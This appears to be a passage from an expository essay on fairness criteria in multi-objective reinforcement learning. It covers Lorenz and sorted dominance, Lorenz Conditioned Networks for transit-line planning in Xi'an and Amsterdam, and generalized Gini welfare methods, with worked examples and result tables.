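Management researchers face a similar problem when they know only roughly how much each criterion should count. *Multicriteria analysis with partial information about the weighting coefficients* (1995) introduces a family of incomplete rankings for such cases. Rough knowledge of the weights could also save work in reinforcement learning, where many algorithms train a separate policy for each set of weights.

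Five evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1 missed P2 in the earlier example based on Xia and Herrmann's method. If the designer knows that w is between 1 and 2, agent 2's share of the total weight is between 1/2 and 2/3. Five evenly spaced shares in that range correspond to exchange rates of 1, 1.18, 1.4, 1.67 and 2. Training with these rates finds P1 twice, P2 once and P3 twice. This takes the same number of training runs, but none of them uses weights the designer has already ruled out.

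The saving depends on the bounds being right. A machine that trains only for rates between 0.5 and 1.2 learns P1 every time. If the jurors later decide that agent 2's reward should count for more, the machine will have no other policy until it trains again.

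## Transit lines in Xi'an and Amsterdam: Lorenz dominance

Bounds on exchange rates shorten a Pareto front when people know only roughly how the agents' rewards compare. But a front can be too long even when everyone accepts a common scale, because people may still disagree about how much equality matters. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a program that learns to plan public transit lines. Each group's return is the share of its travel demand that a line serves. The program discards a line if another has at least as high a total return and spreads it more evenly across the groups.

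### Sorted dominance

Ordinary dominance compares each agent's return under one policy with the same agent's return under another. Sorted dominance ignores which agent receives which return. It sorts each policy's returns from lowest to highest, then compares the lowest with the lowest, and so on up the list. For example, suppose two agents receive (4, 2) under one policy and (1, 3) under another. Neither policy dominates the other in the ordinary sense, but the first dominates after sorting, because (2, 4) is higher than (1, 3) in both positions.

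When all agents' levels can be compared with each other, this is the same as the Suppes-Sen rule, because if any suitable pairing of agents exists, pairing them in sorted order also works.

In the four-policy example, P2 ranks above P3, which ranks above P4. P1 is incomparable with all three because it has the lowest minimum and the highest maximum. Moving from P3 to P2 lowers agent 2's return by 2, but it raises the lowest return from 3 to 4 and leaves the highest at 6.

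### Lorenz dominance

Lorenz dominance goes further by comparing running totals of the sorted returns. The first entry in a policy's Lorenz vector is the lowest return, the second is the sum of the two lowest, and the last is the sum of all returns. One policy Lorenz-dominates another if its Lorenz vector dominates the other's. The name comes from the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show what share of a country's income goes to its poorest residents. Perny and colleagues first applied the idea to multi-objective Markov decision processes.

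Suppose one policy gives two agents returns of (8, 0), and a second policy moves 3 units from the first agent to the second, giving (5, 3). Economists call this a Pigou-Dalton transfer. The Lorenz vector rises from (0, 8) to (3, 8), so the second policy is better under Lorenz dominance. Sorted dominance leaves the two policies unranked because the lowest return rises from 0 to 3 but the highest falls from 8 to 5.

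With two agents, the Lorenz vector consists of the lowest return and the total. One policy therefore Lorenz-dominates another if it is at least as good on both maximin and the total, and better on at least one.

| Policy | Returns | Lorenz vector |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | (10, 1) | (1, 11) |
| P2 | (6, 4) | (4, 10) |
| P3 | (3, 6) | (3, 9) |
| P4 | (5, 3) | (3, 8) |

P1 has the highest total and P2 has the highest minimum, so these two remain. P2 Lorenz-dominates both P3 and P4.

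Lorenz dominance can make a Pareto front much shorter. For example, dividing thirty prizes worth 1, 2, 4 and so on between two agents gives more than a billion Pareto-optimal policies. Sorted dominance removes none of them, because raising the lower return always reduces the higher one. Lorenz dominance leaves only the two most equal divisions, because every division has the same total.

For a less extreme case, suppose there are 1,000 policies and both agents' returns are independent draws from the same distribution. Ordinary dominance leaves about 7.5 policies undominated on average, and sorted dominance leaves about 4.4. If the distribution is uniform, Lorenz dominance leaves about 1.25, and adding more policies hardly changes that number.

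### What the comparisons assume

Like maximin, sorted dominance needs comparable levels, because it has to identify the worst-off agent, but it doesn't need comparable units.

Lorenz dominance requires full comparability, meaning comparable levels and units, because it also involves weighing one agent's gain against another's loss. Squaring the returns in the transfer example turns (8, 0) and (5, 3) into (64, 0) and (25, 9). The second policy's total is now 34, compared with 64 for the first, so it no longer Lorenz-dominates the first.

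Doubling agent 2's rewards in the four-policy example changes the Lorenz vectors to (2, 12) for P1, (6, 14) for P2, (3, 15) for P3 and (5, 11) for P4. P2 and P3 are now undominated, instead of P1 and P2. The table shows the results of multiplying agent 2's rewards by other exchange rates.

| Exchange rate w | Policies left by Lorenz dominance |
|---|---|
| Below 3/4 | P1, P2 and P3 |
| From 3/4 to just below 4/3 | P1 and P2 |
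| From 4/3 to 3/2 | P2 |
| Above 3/2 and up to 6 | P2 and P3 |
| Above 6 | P1, P2 and P3 |

The zero points matter too. If we add 6 to agent 2's original returns instead of multiplying them, P1 Lorenz-dominates all the others.

The choice of units can also determine whether the Lorenz front is short. With the thirty prizes, halving agent 2's rewards increases the number of remaining policies from two to about 716 million. Giving a prize to agent 1 rather than agent 2 now raises the total, so maximizing the total now conflicts with equality. Michailidis and colleagues acknowledge that Lorenz fronts can in theory grow exponentially, although they are usually much smaller than Pareto fronts.

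### Moving between the two rules

The researchers let a planner choose how strictly to apply the fairness test by setting a parameter λ between 0 and 1. For each policy, the program computes

λ · (sorted returns) + (1 − λ) · (Lorenz vector)

and compares the results by ordinary dominance. At λ = 0 this is Lorenz dominance, and at λ = 1 it is sorted dominance.

With two agents, the higher return may fall by at most 1 − λ units for each unit the lower one rises. At λ = 0.5, for example, a change that raises the lower return by 4 counts as an improvement only if the higher return falls by at most 2.

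In the four-policy example, moving from P1 to P2 lowers the higher return by 4 and raises the lower one by only 3, so P1 remains for every λ. If agent 2's rewards are 1.4 times as large, the same move raises the lower return by 4.2. A small change in λ can then have a large effect on which policies remain, since only P2 remains at λ = 0 but P1, P2 and P3 all remain once λ is above about 0.08.

Raising λ never removes a policy from the set. If policy A beats policy B at some λ, A's running totals are all at least as high as B's. Lowering λ gives these totals more weight, so A still beats B.

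Setting λ = 1 does not restore the whole Pareto front, although Michailidis and colleagues describe λ as a balance between Lorenz and Pareto optimality. With the original returns, P3 is excluded for every λ. A planner who cares which agent gets the 6 and which gets the 4 cannot express that by changing λ.

### Lorenz Conditioned Networks

The learning method, Lorenz Conditioned Networks, adapts Pareto Conditioned Networks, which learn from their own best runs to aim for any requested return vector. The new method counts a run as one of the best if no other run Lorenz-dominates it.

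The program's memory holds only 50 or 100 past runs. Like the original method, the basic version deletes runs that are far from the best ones or too similar to others.

But some of the best runs are not very fair. The researchers point out that Lorenz dominance keeps both (8, 0) and (3, 4), because their Lorenz vectors are (0, 8) and (3, 7) and neither dominates the other. They consider this a limitation of Lorenz dominance when one return is very large. P1 and P2 are both kept for the same reason, so the fairness guarantee still allows one agent to get ten times as much as the other.

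Two other versions measure every run's distance from a single reference point. This point is a target for deciding which runs to keep, unlike the reference point in the Nash product, from which agents measure their gains. One version takes the highest total of any run and spreads it equally. For the two runs above, this gives (4, 4), which is 1 unit from (3, 4) but about 5.7 units from (8, 0). The other version uses the average of the best runs, which here is (5.5, 2), equally far from both.

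The program rescales returns to a range of 0 to 1 before it measures these distances, in case the objectives have different scales. This affects which examples the network learns from. The test of Lorenz dominance still adds up the original returns, so those still need a common scale.

### Planning the lines

The program builds one transit line at a time on a grid. It starts from a fixed cell and repeatedly moves to one of the eight neighbouring cells. After each move, every group receives a reward equal to the additional share of its travel demand that the line now serves.

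The Xi'an map has 841 cells of one square kilometre each, and a line has 20 steps. Travel demand comes from a month of location data from 25 million mobile phones. The Amsterdam map has 1,645 cells of half a square kilometre, and a line has 10 steps. No phone data were available for Amsterdam, so the researchers estimated demand from a formula based on distance and how often people visit places.

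The researchers ranked the cells by average house price and divided them into 2 to 10 equal-sized groups. They trained each method for up to 30,000 steps, repeated each experiment five times, and compared the results with those of Pareto Conditioned Networks and a method based on weighted sums.

They used three main scores:

- Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible returns a set of lines dominates.
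- Expected utility is the average, over many weightings of the groups, of the highest weighted sum that any line in the set achieves.
- Sen welfare is the total return multiplied by 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality.

Sen welfare favours equality by design. With the usual formula for the Gini coefficient, it is a weighted sum of the sorted returns, with the largest weight on the lowest. The weights are in the ratio 3 to 1 for two groups, and 19 to 17 to 15 and so on, down to 1, for ten groups. A policy that Lorenz-dominates another therefore always has higher Sen welfare. A good score shows that the program achieved its aim, but gives no independent reason to prefer that aim.

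### Results in the two cities

The table gives normalized scores for three and ten groups, with the highest score in each row in bold.

| City and groups | Score | Pareto | Basic Lorenz | Lorenz, equal target | Lorenz, average target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an, 3 | Hypervolume | **0.93** | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Xi'an, 3 | Expected utility | **0.97** | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Xi'an, 3 | Sen welfare | 0.78 | 0.91 | **0.96** | 0.92 |
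| Xi'an, 10 | Hypervolume | 0.00 | **0.46** | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Xi'an, 10 | Expected utility | 0.27 | 0.38 | **0.92** | 0.22 |
| Xi'an, 10 | Sen welfare | 0.43 | **0.81** | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Amsterdam, 3 | Hypervolume | **0.80** | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Amsterdam, 3 | Expected utility | **0.95** | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Amsterdam, 3 | Sen welfare | 0.69 | **0.88** | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Amsterdam, 10 | Hypervolume | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
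| Amsterdam, 10 | Expected utility | 0.32 | 0.50 | **0.92** | 0.36 |
| Amsterdam, 10 | Sen welfare | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.38 | **0.82** |

With three groups, the Pareto method did better on hypervolume and expected utility, and the Lorenz methods did better on Sen welfare, as one would expect from their aims. With ten groups in Xi'an, the basic Lorenz method also beat the Pareto method on hypervolume and expected utility, which is more surprising because neither score is designed to favour equality.

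Michailidis and colleagues explain that the Pareto front grows so quickly with the number of groups that the network cannot learn it well. That seems right. A complete Pareto front has the highest possible hypervolume by definition, so a score of zero means that training failed. With more memory or longer training, the Pareto method might catch up.

In Amsterdam, every method tested had a hypervolume of zero with five or more groups. A likely reason is that a ten-step line misses at least one group entirely. Hypervolume multiplies the groups' returns, so a line adds zero if any group's return is zero.

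The weighted-sum method did badly in Xi'an, where its Sen welfare was never above 0.26. However, its designers had trained it for more than 200,000 steps on larger problems. In Amsterdam with four groups, it had the highest expected utility of any method, 0.92, compared with 0.21 for the basic Lorenz method.

With two or three groups in Xi'an, the Pareto method left a planner fewer than ten policies to compare, but with ten groups it left more than sixty. The basic Lorenz method and the version with an average target produced fewer than ten regardless of the number of groups. The version with an equal target produced few policies with up to six groups, but with ten groups it produced almost as many as the Pareto method. Since each program could store at most 100 runs, the true fronts may contain many more policies.

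Raising λ from 0 to 1 increased hypervolume and lowered Sen welfare. In one example, the lines for the two settings started from the same cell and ran in similar directions, but had stations in different places.

### A test without a common unit

The researchers also tested their method on Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine trades treasure against time. Their method had a hypervolume of 22,838, compared with an average of about 22,845 for the Pareto method, and they concluded that the two performed equally well.

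The small difference arises because Lorenz dominance removes the treasures worth 2, 3, 5 and 8 if one unit of treasure is worth one step. For example, the nearest treasure returns (1, −1), so its Lorenz vector is (−1, 0), which dominates the vector (−8, 0) for the treasure worth 8. All ten treasures have a hypervolume of 22,855, measured from a point with no treasure and 200 steps, and the remaining six have exactly 22,838.

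Treating one unit of treasure as equal to one step is arbitrary. If we measured treasure in units a tenth as large, every treasure's value would be ten times as high and all ten policies would remain. Losing four policies here barely changes the hypervolume, because the richest treasure accounts for almost all of it.

### Why share of demand can serve as a common unit

A common scale is easier to justify in the transit problem. A group's return is zero when the line serves none of its demand and 100% when the line serves all of it, so the zero point and the unit mean the same thing for every group. A planner can also measure these returns without asking people how satisfied they are.

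Equal shares of demand can represent very different numbers of trips. Suppose group A makes 100,000 trips a day and group B makes 20,000. One line serves 20% of each group's demand, and another serves 15% of A's and 24% of B's. The first line Lorenz-dominates the second if we compare shares. If we compare trips, neither line dominates the other, because the second serves more trips for B, the group with fewer trips served under both lines (4,800 instead of 4,000), but fewer trips in total (19,800 instead of 24,000).

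Shares also don't measure how much a trip matters. Residents with cars may lose little if the line misses them, while people without cars may be unable to reach work. Using shares, like normalizing returns, is therefore a decision to treat groups equally in one respect. This is reasonable for a public service because residents can understand and debate it, and because adding a disastrous line to the options would not change the scale.

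Private rewards usually have no such scale, even if two owners of a robot both report returns from 0 to 100. An owner might also exaggerate. In the four-policy example, agent 2 could double its reported returns to remove P1, its least favourite policy, and bring back P3, its favourite.

### Generalized Gini welfare

A planner who wants one policy instead of a short list can use a generalized Gini function. It multiplies the lowest return by the largest weight, the next-lowest by a smaller weight, and so on, then adds up the results. For two agents, the score is

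ω · (lower return) + (1 − ω) · (higher return)

where ω is between 1/2 and 1. The weights belong to positions in the sorted list, not to particular agents, so the function needs full comparability just as Lorenz dominance does. P1 has the highest score in the four-policy example if ω is below 4/7, and P2 does if it is above.

We can rewrite the same score as

(2ω − 1) · (lower return) + (1 − ω) · (total)

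Both multipliers are positive, so a policy that Lorenz-dominates another scores higher for every permitted ω. Conversely, a policy that scores higher than another for every permitted ω Lorenz-dominates it. This holds for any number of agents. Planners who all give more weight to worse-off agents, but disagree about how much more, can therefore agree that one policy is better than another exactly when it Lorenz-dominates the other.

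*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (*Reinforcement Learning Journal*, 2025; also online, June 2026) trains one network to maximize the generalized Gini score for many different weights, so a user can choose the weights after training. According to the paper, training Lorenz Conditioned Networks on specific target returns limits how well they can respond to unseen preferences.

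The paper develops three versions of the method. The first chooses each action by its immediate reward and expected future returns. The second also tracks what each agent has already received. Suppose the agents have received 10 and 0, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the machine can now give them either (0, 10) or (5, 5). If only future rewards count, (5, 5) scores 5 and (0, 10) scores 2. But (5, 5) would bring the totals to (15, 5), which scores 7, while (0, 10) would bring them to (10, 10), which scores 10. A machine that ignores past rewards would therefore choose (5, 5), the less fair option.

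The third version can choose actions at random. With the same weights, P2 scores 4.4 in the four-policy example, while a lottery that follows P3 with probability 40% and P2 otherwise gives each agent an expected return of 4.8 and so scores 4.8. Lorenz dominance would have removed P3, ruling out this lottery. Michailidis and colleagues consider only policies without randomness, so this problem does not arise in their work.

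Randomness also matters for the paper's theorem that the convex coverage set always contains a policy with the highest generalized Gini score. The theorem is true if the set includes lotteries. Without them, the set would leave out P2 if P2 gave agent 2 a return of 3.8 instead of 4, even though P2 would still score higher than P1, P3 and P4 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The proof uses a best policy for each way of assigning the weights to the agents, but these may be different policies. The paper acknowledges that its methods may miss policies in the hollows of a front.

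The researchers tested their methods on three simulated problems with two, three and seven objectives, repeating each test five times. The methods had the highest generalized Gini scores on all three. They were trained to maximize that function, so this is the same kind of evidence as the Lorenz methods' Sen welfare scores. The paper does not compare them with Lorenz Conditioned Networks.

The version with randomness produced an average of 15 policies with two objectives, 36 with three and 51 with seven. The paper counts having more policies as an advantage because it gives users more variety, while Michailidis and colleagues want sets that planners can manage. A large set is less of a problem if users choose by stating weights, since they don't have to compare all the policies.

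Those weights make sense only if the returns share a scale. In the problem with two objectives, a machine manages populations of sea otters and the abalones they eat, and the paper treats balanced population densities as fair. Both species are endangered, so keeping both alive is a sensible goal. But the two species may need very different densities to survive, so equal densities could leave one safe and the other close to extinction.
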